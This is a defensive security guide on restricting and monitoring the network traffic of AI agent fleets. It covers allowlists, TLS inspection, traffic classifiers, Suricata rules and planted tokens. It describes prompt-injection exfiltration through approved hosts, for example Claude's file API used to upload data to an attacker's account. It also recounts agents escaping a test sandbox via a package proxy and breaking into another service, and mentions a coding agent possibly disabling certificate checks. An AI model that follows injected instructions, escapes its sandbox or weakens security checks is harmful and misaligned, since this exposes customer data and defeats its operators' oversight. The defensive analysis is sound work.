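Some agents have to read the web, which no short allowlist can cover. One compromise is to give them cached pages that a search provider has already collected. An agent with a live connection can leak private data to a site through the web address it requests, as in ShadowLeak. If the agent gets the page from the provider's store instead, the site receives nothing.

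The search provider still receives the agent's queries, which may contain customer details. A cached page can also be out of date, and it can contain injected instructions just as a live one can. But an agent that follows such instructions can't deliver data to the attacker simply by opening a page. This protection holds only if the search tool never fetches a page live when its store lacks a copy. OpenAI's rule of accepting addresses its crawler has already encountered works on a similar principle, although ChatGPT may still contact the site.

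A package mirror can also be either a cached copy that holds only approved packages or a delayed live connection that fetches whatever an agent requests. The cached copy is safer, but somebody has to approve each new package.

### Permitted destinations that accept data for anyone's account

An allowlist controls which hosts can receive data, but the risk often depends on who owns the account on the host. For example, Anthropic's Claude runs programs in a sandbox called the code interpreter. In 2025, this sandbox had network access, which was on by default on certain plans, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. The default setting, labelled "Package managers only", allowed connections to a short list of hosts that also included Anthropic's own API.

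Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, showed that data can leak through an approved host. Anthropic's API includes a file service that stores each upload in the account that owns the request's key. A document with hidden instructions could therefore cause Claude to send a user's data to an outsider's account, up to 30 megabytes per file. Filtering by host name would not have blocked the uploads because every connection went to an approved host run by Anthropic. The traffic also started in Anthropic's cloud, where a customer's sensors could not detect it.

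Rehberger submitted the problem to Anthropic's reporting programme on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the ticket an hour later as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. On 30 October Rehberger added that Anthropic had confirmed such reports were in scope and that it had closed this one because of a process error. Anthropic's documentation already warned that Claude could be tricked into sending information to third parties. It advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected, which is a lot to ask of someone using an agent to save time. Two days after Anthropic released Cowork, its agent for general office work, PromptArmor reported that the weakness remained and affected Cowork too. Customers should ask Anthropic whether it has been fixed before they rely on the default list.

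As a remedy, Rehberger proposes that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. An organisation can apply the same idea to its own agents, although the method varies by service. For cloud storage, AWS describes a policy on the private connection between a customer's network and the storage service. The policy blocks every operation on storage that belongs to another organisation, whichever credentials the agent uses, including an attacker's key.

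For other services, the proxy can add the credential. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a proxy that inserts the organisation's secret into each request after the request leaves the sandbox. The agent never holds the secret, so it can't leak it. But this doesn't automatically restrict requests to the organisation's account. In Cloudflare's sample code, the proxy replaces the value of one named field and passes the others along unchanged, so an outsider's key could get through if the service also accepts a key in another field. To prevent this, the proxy has to remove or refuse every credential it didn't add. Several large office and cloud services offer a simpler option, in which the customer's proxy lists the permitted organisations in each request and the service rejects logins to any others.

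### Permitted services with wider access than the agent

The second main weakness of an allowlist is that a permitted service may have network access that the agent lacks and may pass it on, as the approved Microsoft relay did in EchoLeak. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) draws the same lesson from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left a test sandbox through an allowlisted package proxy and then broke into Hugging Face. According to GitLab, an agent that can take over an allowed destination can also reach whatever that destination can reach. The organisation should therefore check what each service on the allowlist accepts and what it can contact.

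GitLab recommends four measures for package proxies, and they suit most shared services. The first is to block functions that an ordinary client never uses, such as the administration pages. The second is to restrict the proxy's outbound connections to the registries it copies, so that an agent that takes over the proxy gains very little. The third is to monitor the proxy's traffic, which normally consists of short connections and small downloads with few errors, so long connections, large outbound transfers and repeated requests for nonexistent packages stand out. The fourth is to secure any service that an untrusted agent can reach as though it were exposed to the public internet. In the illustrative organisation, an outside operator runs the package mirror, so the first two measures depend on that operator. If the operator won't take them, the organisation can run its own mirror.

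Products also allow destinations that aren't on the customer's list. Foundry separately permits the connections its platform requires, so a default of "deny" doesn't block everything. Copilot's firewall always allows some GitHub hosts. GitLab's sandbox always allows four destinations, including the machine that runs the agent's container. The agent may therefore be able to reach any service listening on that machine, so those services belong in the review too.

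### What government guidance asks for

On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; CISA, 2026). The AI company TinyFish calls it the first coordinated guidance from several governments written specifically for agent security. The guidance warns that agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, including prompt injection. It tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. It also advises introducing agents gradually, for low-risk tasks, with strict limits on their privileges and continuous monitoring.

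Under the guidance, a person should approve any action where an error would have serious consequences. Cybersecurity Dive quotes network egress as one of its examples, along with system resets and the deletion of critical records. Approving every outbound connection would be impossible for a busy fleet. At ten seconds each, reviewing the illustrative organisation's 400,000 daily connections would take about 1,100 hours a day, or roughly 140 full-time reviewers, who would soon be approving everything without reading it. A workable interpretation is that people approve each new destination and, separately, any unusual transfer, such as a bulk export of customer records. An allowlist with a named approver for each entry would meet the first of these requirements.

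### The cost in usefulness

How much a strict allowlist limits an agent depends on the agent's job. A support agent that updates records in one application loses almost nothing. A coding agent can't read the documentation of an unfamiliar library or install a package from a new source until somebody approves it. A research agent restricted to four hosts can barely do its job. AWS acknowledges that agents often need outside tools for normal work, but still advises permitting specific endpoints instead of broad categories.

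Vendors reduce the friction with ready-made lists, but these can allow more destinations than a project needs. Copilot's recommended allowlist covers operating-system packages, container registries and the package registries of a dozen programming languages, though few projects use that many. Public registries also typically let anyone with an account publish. Rehberger suspected that other hosts on Claude's default list could be misused in much the same way as the file service. An organisation that runs an internal package registry can switch off the recommended list and permit only that registry.

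Dividing the work between agents is often a better way to keep them useful. One agent can browse the web without access to private data, while another handles customer records and has a short allowlist. The first agent may pass on injected instructions along with its findings, but the second still can't contact the attacker's server. Dividing the work slows it somewhat and takes some engineering. The organisation can check whether its allowlists are too tight by counting how many blocked requests lead to a new entry and measuring how long the agents waited for it.

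### The allowlist for the illustrative organisation

The organisation's four outside services all use port 443. The host names below are invented.

| Destination | Reason for the entry | Permitted programs and requests | Restriction on the account or service |
|---|---|---|---|
| `api.model.example` | Every task sends its conversation to the model and receives a reply | The agent's program; model calls only, with no access to file storage | The organisation's own account, using a key that the proxy adds |
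| `packages.mirror.example` | The agents' tools need software libraries and security updates | The package installer; downloads only | A read-only account; the mirror may contact only the registries that it copies |
| `git.codehost.example` | The scripts that the agents run and repair are stored there | Git; downloads and uploads for named repositories | Repositories that belong to the organisation, none of them public |
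| `support.crm.example` | Agents read and update customer accounts for support workers | The customer-record tool; the paths for reading and updating records | The organisation's own customer area, with outside sharing switched off |

The first two columns are the minimum, and the proxy can enforce them by host name alone. Limits on programs require software on the agents' machines or a sandbox such as OpenShell. Limits on requests and keys require a proxy that decrypts traffic, unless the service can enforce them through its own permissions.

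The list of allowed destinations has no text-sharing sites, so if an agent tried to post an error log full of customer names to one, the firewall would block the connection and the security team would get an alert. The list also leaves out public DNS resolvers, software makers' usage-reporting services, and the web in general. If somebody needs to read a link in a customer's ticket, a support worker can open it on a computer outside the agents' network.

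## Monitoring encrypted traffic

TLS encrypts the traffic to all four hosts on the illustrative organisation's allowlist. A sensor between the agents and the proxy can record the size of an upload to the business application, but not its contents. The organisation can work with what encryption leaves visible, or decrypt the traffic at the proxy. Decryption reveals far more, but for some destinations its drawbacks outweigh that benefit.

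### What encryption leaves visible

TLS leaves the addresses and ports readable, along with the size, direction and arrival time of each packet. Encryption barely changes the length of what it hides. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, a study of encrypted chatbot traffic, give the relationship as:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + a small constant

If a request is 200 bytes longer before encryption, it is therefore 200 bytes longer afterwards, unless the program compresses or pads it first.

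The host name is usually readable too. One server may host many websites, so a program names the one it wants in the Server Name Indication (SNI) field of the first TLS handshake message, which is sent before encryption starts. Four technologies reduce what a sensor can read.

| Technology | What it hides from a sensor without the keys | What the sensor can still record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
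| TLS 1.3 | The server's certificate and most of the handshake | Host name, addresses, sizes and times | First published in 2018; current text from July 2026 |
| Encrypted Client Hello | The host name | The hosting provider's name, addresses, sizes and times | Proposed standard since March 2026 |
| Encrypted DNS | The names a machine looks up | A connection to a resolver | Standards from 2016 (over TLS), 2018 (over HTTPS) and 2022 (over QUIC) |
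| QUIC | Control information that TCP sends unencrypted, such as acknowledgements | Addresses, ports, sizes, times and usually the host name | Standard since 2021 |

Under TLS 1.2, a sensor could read the server's certificate and detect, for example, that it was only a day old. TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate but leaves the host name visible.

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the host name as well. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) describes a hosting provider publishing an encryption key, usually through DNS. The program uses that key to encrypt its real opening message, including the host name, and places the result inside a second opening message that names only the provider. The provider decrypts the inner message and either completes the handshake or passes it to the right server. If the business application shared a provider with thousands of other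 sites, a sensor could identify the provider but not the site. A site with its own IP address gains little from ECH, because the address still identifies it.

The illustrative organisation's proxy still receives the destination when a connection uses ECH, because an agent has to give the proxy the host name before the handshake begins. But ECH hides the name in the handshake, so an IDS can't compare the two names. A mismatch would suggest that a program requested a permitted site and then tried to reach another one at the same provider. Alerting on every handshake that contains an ECH field wouldn't help much, because programs can send a dummy field to disguise which connections really use ECH.

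An organisation can turn ECH off on the machines it manages. Rescorla and colleagues mention doing this through group policy, which works if the program follows the policy. An organisation can also remove ECH keys from its resolver's answers, though a program may have a key built in. The illustrative organisation's agents don't need to look up outside names, so its resolver can refuse those queries, which also withholds the keys. A proxy that decrypts traffic can turn ECH off too, but only if the program accepts the proxy's certificate for the provider's name.

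Encrypted DNS protects a query on its way to the resolver, but the resolver can still read it. The log of queries therefore stays complete as long as every machine uses the organisation's resolver. Queries sent to an outside resolver over HTTPS would look like ordinary web traffic. In the illustrative organisation, that connection would fail because the allowlist contains no outside resolver.

QUIC carries web traffic over UDP, with TLS 1.3 built in. A firewall can't follow the opening and closing of a QUIC connection as it can with TCP, and many inspection products can't decrypt QUIC traffic. Anyone on the path can work out the keys that protect the first packets, so a sensor with software that supports this can usually recover the host name. Blocking QUIC is simpler, because web programs generally fall back to TCP and the organisation's rule against direct outbound traffic already covers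 UDP.

Whether the four permitted services and the agents' software support these technologies matters more here than how widely the web has adopted them. Firefox and Chrome have supported ECH since 2023, but agents mostly connect through programming libraries, where support varies. The organisation can check each service's DNS records for an ECH key and use its sensor to count attempted QUIC connections and the connections using each TLS version. It should repeat these checks after major software updates.

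### Decrypting traffic at the proxy

In TLS inspection, a proxy decrypts traffic, examines it and encrypts it again before forwarding it. This depends on a certificate authority (CA), which signs certificates to confirm that a host name belongs to the holder of a particular key. Computers come with a list of trusted CAs, and an organisation can add its own CA to the list on machines it manages.

Suppose an agent updates a record in the business application:

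1. The agent asks the proxy for a connection, and the proxy checks the host name against the allowlist.
2. The proxy opens a TLS connection to the application and checks the application's real certificate.
3. The proxy creates a substitute certificate for the same host name, signs it with the organisation's CA and presents it to the agent. The agent's machine trusts that CA, so the handshake succeeds.
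4. The agent encrypts its request with keys that it shares with the proxy. The proxy decrypts the request and can read the full address, the credentials, the form fields and any attachment.
5. The proxy applies its rules, encrypts the request with the keys that it shares with the application, and sends it on. The reply takes the same route in reverse.

The proxy sits between two encrypted connections, and the data is readable only inside it. The proxy can therefore enforce rules on paths, methods and accounts, and search for known secrets. An IDS elsewhere on the network still receives encrypted traffic unless the proxy sends it a decrypted copy. Inspection removes only the TLS layer, so if a compromised component encrypts a file before sending it, the proxy recovers only the encrypted file.

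For the model API, the organisation can often get the same access without a substitute certificate. Canale and Soulis describe gateways, programs that sit between agents and a model's provider. The organisation can point the agents' model API setting to its own gateway, which has an ordinary certificate for the gateway's name. The gateway reads each request and opens a separate connection to the provider. The proxy must refuse direct connections from the agents to the model API, or a compromised component could change the setting back.

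### What inspection costs

Some programs reject the proxy's substitute certificate. A few use pinning, which means they accept only a particular certificate or key for a service. Others, including many Python and Java programs, keep their own lists of trusted CAs, so administrators have to add the new CA in several places. A service that also requires a client certificate will refuse the connection, because the proxy doesn't have the agent's private key.

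The usual remedy is to exempt the destination from inspection, which brings back the blind spot. A worse one is to turn off certificate checks in the program, which would then accept a certificate from anyone. A developer in a hurry might do that, and so might a coding agent asked to fix a connection error. The organisation should search the agents' scripts and settings for disabled certificate checks, especially in the first weeks of inspection.

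The proxy also handles every API key and customer record in the inspected traffic in readable form. Anyone who stole the CA's private key could impersonate any website to every machine that trusts the CA. The organisation should therefore create a separate CA for the agents' machines, so that staff laptops never trust it, and keep its private key in dedicated hardware. The organisation may also be able to limit the CA to the domains on the allowlist, although some software ignores such limits. The proxy should log the content of a request only when a rule requires it, because a log of everything would itself be an attractive target.

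Inspection usually involves processing personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation needs a lawful basis for this, has to inform the people concerned, and may collect only what it needs. If the risk to those people is likely to be high, it has to assess that risk beforehand. Laws on workplace monitoring and intercepted communications vary by country, and some require the employer to consult staff representatives. The agents' traffic is less sensitive than staff browsing, which may include banking and medical appointments, but it still contains customer records and whatever the support workers typed. Some monitoring can avoid the problem. Canale and Soulis designed their detection program never to read content and to show the user a notice when it finds an agent.

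A badly built proxy can also weaken the encryption. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric et al., 2017) detected interception by looking for handshakes that didn't match the browser named in the request. It used traffic to Mozilla's update servers, several shopping sites and Cloudflare's network. Security products or other software had intercepted between 4% and 11% of connections, depending on the network. Interception made 97% of the affected connections to Mozilla less secure, 32% of those to the shopping sites and 54% of those to Cloudflare. Some products accepted outdated encryption or failed to check the server's certificate properly.

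Those figures are too old to describe current products, but the agent still depends on the proxy to check the real certificate, because it receives only the substitute. In 2019, the US National Security Agency advised organisations to decrypt traffic only once within their network, because each additional proxy adds another place where things can go wrong. The illustrative organisation can test its own proxy by connecting through it to test sites with expired, self-signed and mismatched certificates, all of which the proxy should refuse.

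### Identifying programs by their handshakes

A sensor can gather information about a program without decrypting its traffic, because the program's first handshake message lists the TLS versions, encryption methods and optional features it supports, and these lists differ between software libraries. JA3, which engineers at Salesforce released in 2017, condenses five fields from this message into a short code called a fingerprint. In 2023, Chrome began to randomise the order of one list, so the same browser produced a different JA3 fingerprint on almost every connection. JA4, which the security company FoxIO released later that year, avoids this problem by sorting the lists first.

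Fingerprints work well for a fleet of similar agents. If the permitted programs on the 200 machines produce only six fingerprints, a seventh means that somebody has updated a library or that an unexpected program is making connections, and either is worth checking. However, a fingerprint identifies only the library that made the connection, not the connection's purpose. If a tampered package sent data through the agent's usual Python library, the connection would have the agent's usual fingerprint. An attacker can also copy a fingerprint. The sensor must be on the agents' side of any decrypting proxy, because all connections beyond the proxy carry the proxy's fingerprint.

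### Inferring topics and agents from packet sizes and times

Classifiers can extract more information from encrypted traffic by analysing a whole sequence of packets. Many chatbots send their answers a word or part of a word at a time, so the packet sizes reflect the lengths of the words. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an eavesdropper could use this to identify the topic of a conversation.

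Researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted replies, then trained classifiers to pick out the conversations about money laundering. They used 20 of the 100 versions only for testing. The score combines precision with recall, the share of target conversations found, and a perfect classifier gets 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models and between 71% and 93% for the others.

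Nearly half of the conversations McDonald and Bar Or collected were about money laundering, a far higher share than in real traffic. They therefore projected the precision for a case with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the target topic. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision at settings that find between 5% and 20% of the target conversations.

This projection is much less certain than it looks. At the setting that finds half of the target conversations, the projected precision is 100% for some models and then drops straight to 10.5% for the next group. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated conversations would produce that drop, so the test set was probably about that size. If so, a classifier with no false alarms in the test could still have an actual false-positive rate of 0.13%. Among 10,000 unrelated conversations and one on the target topic, it would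 then raise 13 false alarms and have at most a one-in-five chance of flagging the target conversation, so its precision would be below 2%. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative interpretation.

They also collected their data before OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI deployed defences. In their test, one defence, random padding, reduced the score for one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. A defender who relied on these patterns could therefore lose accuracy whenever a provider improved its customers' privacy. The study also examined replies coming into the user's network, whereas exfiltration through the model API would be in the requests going out.

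*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system meant to identify agents instead of topics. AgentPrint analyses the traffic between a user's browser and ChatGPT while the user works with a custom agent from OpenAI's store. It divides each session into 1,800 time windows, counts the packets and bytes in each direction, and passes the counts to a neural network. For example, an agent that searched for scientific papers produced one burst of traffic during the search and another while it wrote the summary.

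The main dataset contained 7,311 sessions with 50 popular agents. AgentPrint identified the agent with a macro-F1 of 0.866 out of 1, a score that combines precision and recall and gives each agent equal weight. When the researchers added agents from outside the 50, the score was 0.848. AgentPrint could also distinguish types of behaviour, such as generating an image or calling an outside service, though the paper reports a score of 0.924 for this in the main text and 0.889 in the appendix. Zhang and colleagues left out agents that used no special tools, which probably made the task easier, because AgentPrint had the most trouble with agents that mainly produced text.

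The illustrative organisation's 200 agents do similar work with the same software, so a classifier like AgentPrint might recognise a support agent but not identify which one it is. It also wouldn't capture a leak like ShadowLeak, because the agents' tools ran on OpenAI's servers and AgentPrint recorded only the traffic on the user's side.

### Test data that gave away the answers

Classifiers of encrypted traffic have often scored well in research for the wrong reasons. A classifier can learn a feature that matches the right answer only by accident in its dataset, which researchers call shortcut learning. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) gives the example of timestamps in TCP packets, which may identify a mobile app in one dataset but become useless when a system randomises them or turns them off. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) examined ISCX VPN-nonVPN, a widely used collection of recorded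 traffic, and warned that a classifier could recognise applications from their combination of port and protocol. *SoK* (Wickramasinghe and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this research, reports that most proposed classifiers of encrypted traffic had mistakenly used unencrypted traffic from old datasets.

Researchers often divide recorded connections at random between training and testing, so connections from the same computer appear in both. *Shortcut in Generalization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this shortcut by keeping all connections opened by one computer in either the training set or the test set. On the ISCX data, the macro-F1 of YaTC, a leading classifier, fell from 78.3 to 23.2 out of 100. On a second dataset, which includes malware traffic, it fell from 99.1 to 75.2.

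In a separate experiment, they varied how many source addresses the training and test data shared. Accuracy was 32 to 33 points higher when the data shared all addresses than when it shared none. When they hid the addresses, ports and other identifiers, the gain was only about 8 points, so most of the advantage had come from recognising particular machines.

It isn't clear how much this criticism applies to Whisper Leak and AgentPrint. Neither gives its classifier the computers' addresses, which rules out the most obvious shortcut, and Whisper Leak tested its classifiers on wordings of the target question that weren't in the training data. But AgentPrint's sessions all came from three cloud machines in Singapore, and the researchers split them at random between training and testing. Neither study tested its classifiers on a different organisation's network.

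Packet sizes and times probably contain real information. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) removed the server name from several datasets and found that LEXNet, an existing classifier, still labelled 76% of samples in a QUIC dataset correctly. It also found that methods based on a single kind of evidence tended to do well only on datasets that suited them. An organisation should therefore test such a classifier on its own traffic before buying it, using traffic from machines and weeks that weren't in the training data.

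### Why recognising traffic doesn't show theft

Even a classifier that perfectly identified what each of the 200 agents was doing could miss a theft. It might correctly report that a support agent had updated a customer's record and attached a file, when an injected instruction had led the agent to attach another customer's file. Whether the transfer was theft depends on whose file it was and who could open the record, and packet sizes and times don't contain that information. Classifiers are better suited to finding unapproved agents on staff laptops, where the defender wants to know which agent is running.

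Small secrets are harder to detect than whole files. Suppose requests to the business application average 6,000 bytes, with a standard deviation of 2,000 bytes, and a compromised component adds a 200-byte secret to an average-sized request. The request grows by 3.3%, which is only 0.1 standard deviations.

An alert for any request above 12,000 bytes, three standard deviations over the average, would miss this one. Even if the component added the secret to a request picked at random, the chance of an alert would rise only from 0.135% to 0.187%, assuming that request sizes follow a normal distribution. If each of the 400,000 daily connections carried one such request, the same threshold would also produce about 540 false alarms a day.

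A 200-byte secret would stand out in traffic that hardly varies. If a program checks for updates with the same 410-byte message every time, a 610-byte message deserves an investigation. To find the secret in ordinary requests to the business application, the defender would need to read their content. A decrypting proxy could search that content for the secret, as long as the component hadn't disguised it.

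### Choosing what to decrypt

Decryption makes the most sense where a permitted host accepts uploads to other people's accounts, as the illustrative organisation's code host does. The host name and size of an upload don't show which repository it went to, so the proxy has to read the request to block an upload to a stranger's repository. The code host's own records may not help, because the log of that upload would belong to the stranger.

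The organisation should also be able to read requests to the model API, which contain the agents' conversations. The gateway is the best place to read them because it doesn't need a substitute certificate. It can also enforce the allowlist's limits on keys and file storage.

Whether to inspect the business application's traffic is a closer decision. The application's access log already shows which account changed which record, and the organisation has switched off outside sharing. If the log also covers attachments and arrives within minutes, the organisation could leave this traffic encrypted. But if an agent could log in to another company's account on the same application, the argument for inspecting the code host's traffic applies here too.

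Traffic to the package mirror can stay encrypted. The agents use a read-only account, and a large upload would show in the byte counts. A small secret could still leave in the address of a requested package, but it would reach only the mirror's operator and perhaps the public registries behind the mirror. That risk is acceptable for most secrets, and the organisation can reconsider if the mirror starts to accept uploads.

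Staff laptops need a narrower policy. A decrypting proxy could have recorded the image URL that carried the stolen data in EchoLeak, but decrypting all employee web traffic would be hard to justify for this reason alone. The organisation could instead decrypt only traffic to the hosts that the AI assistant's page can load images from, tell staff which hosts those are, and delete the recorded URLs after a fixed period.

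## Writing rules for known secrets and known bad destinations

After deciding what to decrypt, the organisation has to write rules for what its IDS and proxy should detect. Rules about destinations work even on traffic that stays encrypted, but rules about secrets and customer records work only where the proxy or the model gateway can read the request.

### How an IDS reads a signature

Suricata is an open-source IDS. Its manual, *Rules Format*, divides a rule into an action, a header and a set of options. The rule below raises an alert when a machine contacts a host that received stolen credentials from a tampered software package in March 2026.

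```
alert tls $HOME_NET any -> $EXTERNAL_NET any (msg:"Contact with known malware host"; flow:established,to_server; tls.sni; content:"models.litellm.cloud"; nocase; endswith; sid:1000001; rev:1;)
```

- `alert` is the action. On an inline sensor, `drop` would block the packet as well.
- The header runs from `tls` to the opening bracket. It limits the rule to TLS connections from any port on the organisation's machines to any port on an outside machine. The organisation defines `$HOME_NET` and `$EXTERNAL_NET` itself.
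- `msg` is the text that the analyst reads.
- `flow` limits the rule to data travelling towards the server on a connection that has completed its opening exchange.
- `tls.sni` directs the search to the host name in the TLS handshake, and `content` gives the text to find there. `nocase` ignores capital letters. `endswith` requires the host name to end with that text, so a longer name that merely contains it doesn't match.
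- `sid` and `rev` are the rule's number and version.

An IDS may have tens of thousands of rules, so Suricata doesn't test each one in full. It searches the traffic for a piece of text from each rule, looking for all of them simultaneously. If it finds a rule's text, it checks that rule's other conditions and raises an alert if they all hold.

The order of the options matters because Suricata would not look for the text in the host name if `content` came before `tls.sni`. An older edition of Suricata's *Rules Format* also describes keywords that apply to the text before them instead of the text after. An analyst who copies part of an old rule into a new one can therefore change its meaning without noticing.

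In the illustrative organisation, this rule would never fire between the agents and their proxy, because the proxy blocks the connection to the host before any TLS handshake begins. The rule belongs at the edge of the staff network, where no short allowlist applies. The analyst may then need the staff proxy's log to identify the laptop.

Few organisations write most of their own rules. Suricata's manual recommends Emerging Threats Open, a free collection, as a source of examples. An organisation should spend its effort on rules nobody else could write, such as those about its own hosts, keys and customers.

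### Rules about the destination

A reputation list contains addresses and host names that somebody has reported as malicious. The proxy, the resolver and the IDS can all use one. An entry goes out of date when a criminal abandons a server and an innocent customer takes over its address.

The allowlist already blocks the 200 agents from reaching almost everything on such a list, but the list can still help rank the refused connections. If one of the day's five was to a reported host, the analyst should start with that one.

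A rule against newly registered domains can block a malicious host before anyone has reported it. The proxy looks up the domain's registration date and refuses the connection if the domain is less than, say, 30 days old. This will occasionally block a supplier's new website, so staff need a quick way to request an exception. An attacker can get around the rule by registering a domain early and waiting, or by using a hosting platform whose domain is years old.

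A protocol mismatch is traffic that doesn't fit the port it uses, such as a connection on port 443 that never begins a TLS handshake. An IDS rule can detect this without reading any content, and it should almost never happen on a network of similar agents. However, malware that sends ordinary HTTPS requests won't trigger the rule.

### Which rules could have stopped the LiteLLM theft

LiteLLM is a software library that lets a program use models from many providers. On 24 March 2026, somebody uploaded two tampered versions to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them, and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, a domain that didn't belong to the project.

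FutureSearch discovered the theft because a bug in the malware overloaded and crashed a computer. The company's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the package arrived as a dependency of an MCP plugin in Cursor, an AI code editor. An engineer noticed the crash and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help find the cause.

FutureSearch had published its report by 12:30 UTC, when the company updated it. *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon*, by the security firm Integrity360, says the attackers registered the domain between 20 and 23 March. Neither the maintainers nor FutureSearch gives a registration date, so the case for a new-domain rule depends on Integrity360's account.

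| Time (UTC) | Event | Rule that could work from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March, 10:39 | The first tampered version appears on PyPI | An allowlist; a rule against newly registered domains |
| 24 March, by 12:30 | FutureSearch publishes its report | A blocklist entry for `models.litellm.cloud` |
| 26 March | LiteLLM adds `checkmarx.zone` to its list of indicators | A blocklist entry for the second domain |

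A blocklist would therefore not have helped for nearly two hours, even if a defender read the report immediately, and many would have learned later. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, passed the warning to a public security mailing list at 14:30 UTC on 25 March, almost 28 hours after the first upload. The second domain took even longer to become known. Integrity360 describes it as a command-and-control server, which sends instructions to malware, so a defender who had blocked only the first domain could have missed an infected machine still contacting the second.

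It isn't clear how long people could install the tampered versions. The maintainers say PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, which would be around 11:19. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* puts the quarantine at 13:38. The earlier time is hard to reconcile with other accounts. Integrity360 dates the discovery to 11:48, and FutureSearch says it was the first to report the problem to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), a later account from the maintainers, says the packages were gone by 16:00. Defenders searching old logs should use the longest window, 10:39 to 16:00, which the maintainers also use when they advise people who installed LiteLLM to check their systems.

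In the illustrative organisation, the proxy would have refused the first upload without anybody knowing about the attack. The analyst could easily have mistaken the refusal for a missing allowlist entry, because a program that uses LiteLLM had tried to reach a host with "litellm" in its name. It would have been worth taking a few minutes to check the domain's age and whether the project's documentation mentions it.

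Rules about content would have failed even at a decrypting proxy, because the malware encrypted the credentials before it opened the connection.

### SesameOp and the reputable AI provider

Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes malware that every destination rule in this section would have missed. Microsoft's incident responders found it in July 2025 on a network where intruders had been for several months. The malware fetched its commands from OpenAI's API and sent the results back there, compressed and encrypted. `api.openai.com` has an excellent reputation, belongs to an old domain, and would be on many organisations' allowlists.

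The intruders used OpenAI's service to leave and collect messages. OpenAI found that the account had made only limited API calls and hadn't used any models, and it disabled the account and its key. Microsoft says the malware exploited no vulnerability in the service, so OpenAI had nothing to patch, and another intruder could misuse another AI provider's storage the same way.

Microsoft's responders found the malware by searching machines for development tools that had loaded unusual libraries. They published a query that other defenders can use to count each program's connections to `api.openai.com` and the machines and days involved. If the illustrative organisation ran a similar query for its model gateway, it would expect one line of results, showing the agent's program connecting from 200 machines every working day. It would investigate if a second program appeared on a single machine.

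The query is weaker on developers' laptops, where many tools now contact AI providers for legitimate reasons. It would also miss malicious code running inside the agent's own program. Restricting accounts through the allowlist works better here, because the gateway would remove the intruder's key and the malware couldn't open its mailbox.

### Recognising secrets and customer records

Data loss prevention (DLP) tools look for sensitive data leaving an environment. Their simplest rules match the format of a secret. Many services start their API keys with a fixed prefix, which makes the keys easy to find. Card numbers are harder to identify because order numbers and tracking codes can also have 16 digits.

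A checksum removes most of these false matches. Card numbers use the Luhn check, which doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of 10. The test number 4417 1234 5678 9113 passes with a total of 70. About one random number in ten passes. If 4,000 requests a day contained a harmless 16-digit number, a rule that looked only for 16 digits would flag all of them, and adding the Luhn check would cut this to about 400. International bank account numbers use a stricter check that about one random number in 97 passes, so it would flag about 41 out of 4,000.

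Exact matching looks for the organisation's actual data instead of a general format. The DLP tool computes a hash, a short code derived from the data, for each protected field in the customer database. It then hashes the words and numbers in each outbound request and checks for matches. The proxy therefore doesn't need a readable copy of the database. The hashes do need a secret key, because without one, anyone who obtained them could hash every possible phone number and look for matches. Short fields cause false alarms. The number 4417 might be a customer number, a price or a port, so the rule should require at least two fields from the same record, such as the customer number and the surname.

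The illustrative organisation's agents send customer records to the business application and the model API all day, so a rule that flagged every record would flag most of their work. The rule has to specify which data may go where. Customer records should never appear in requests to the code host or the package mirror. Each key may go only to the service that issued it. In the business application, a file attached to customer 4417's record shouldn't contain another customer's details.

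That last rule could catch an injected instruction that none of the devices in the original refund example would have detected. It requires decrypted traffic and an attachment with readable text. If the attachment is a scanned letter, the tool has to convert the image to text first.

| Rule | Needs decrypted content? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation list | No | Misses hosts that nobody has reported |
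| Newly registered domain | No | Misses old domains and hosting platforms |
| Protocol mismatch | No | Misses ordinary HTTPS requests |
| Credential pattern | Yes | Misses encoded or encrypted secrets, and passwords with no fixed format |
| Exact match of records | Yes | Misses paraphrases, summaries and most images |
| Planted token in a request | Yes | Misses encoded or encrypted tokens |
| Planted token in use | No, but needs the log of the service that accepts it | Misses a thief who never tries it |

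### Planted tokens

A planted token is a fake credential or record with no legitimate use. The organisation might put a fake cloud key in each agent's settings folder and an invented customer in the database. If either appears in outbound traffic, something has read data that no task required.

A planted credential can also raise an alert after it has left the network. The organisation creates a real key with no permissions and asks the cloud provider to report any attempt to use it. The LiteLLM malware collected cloud credentials, so it would probably have taken such a key. Encryption would have hidden the key in transit, but the provider would have recorded the thief's first attempt to use it. This also works for theft through a hosted assistant, where the organisation has no sensor. If every machine has a different key, the alert also identifies the machine it was stolen from.

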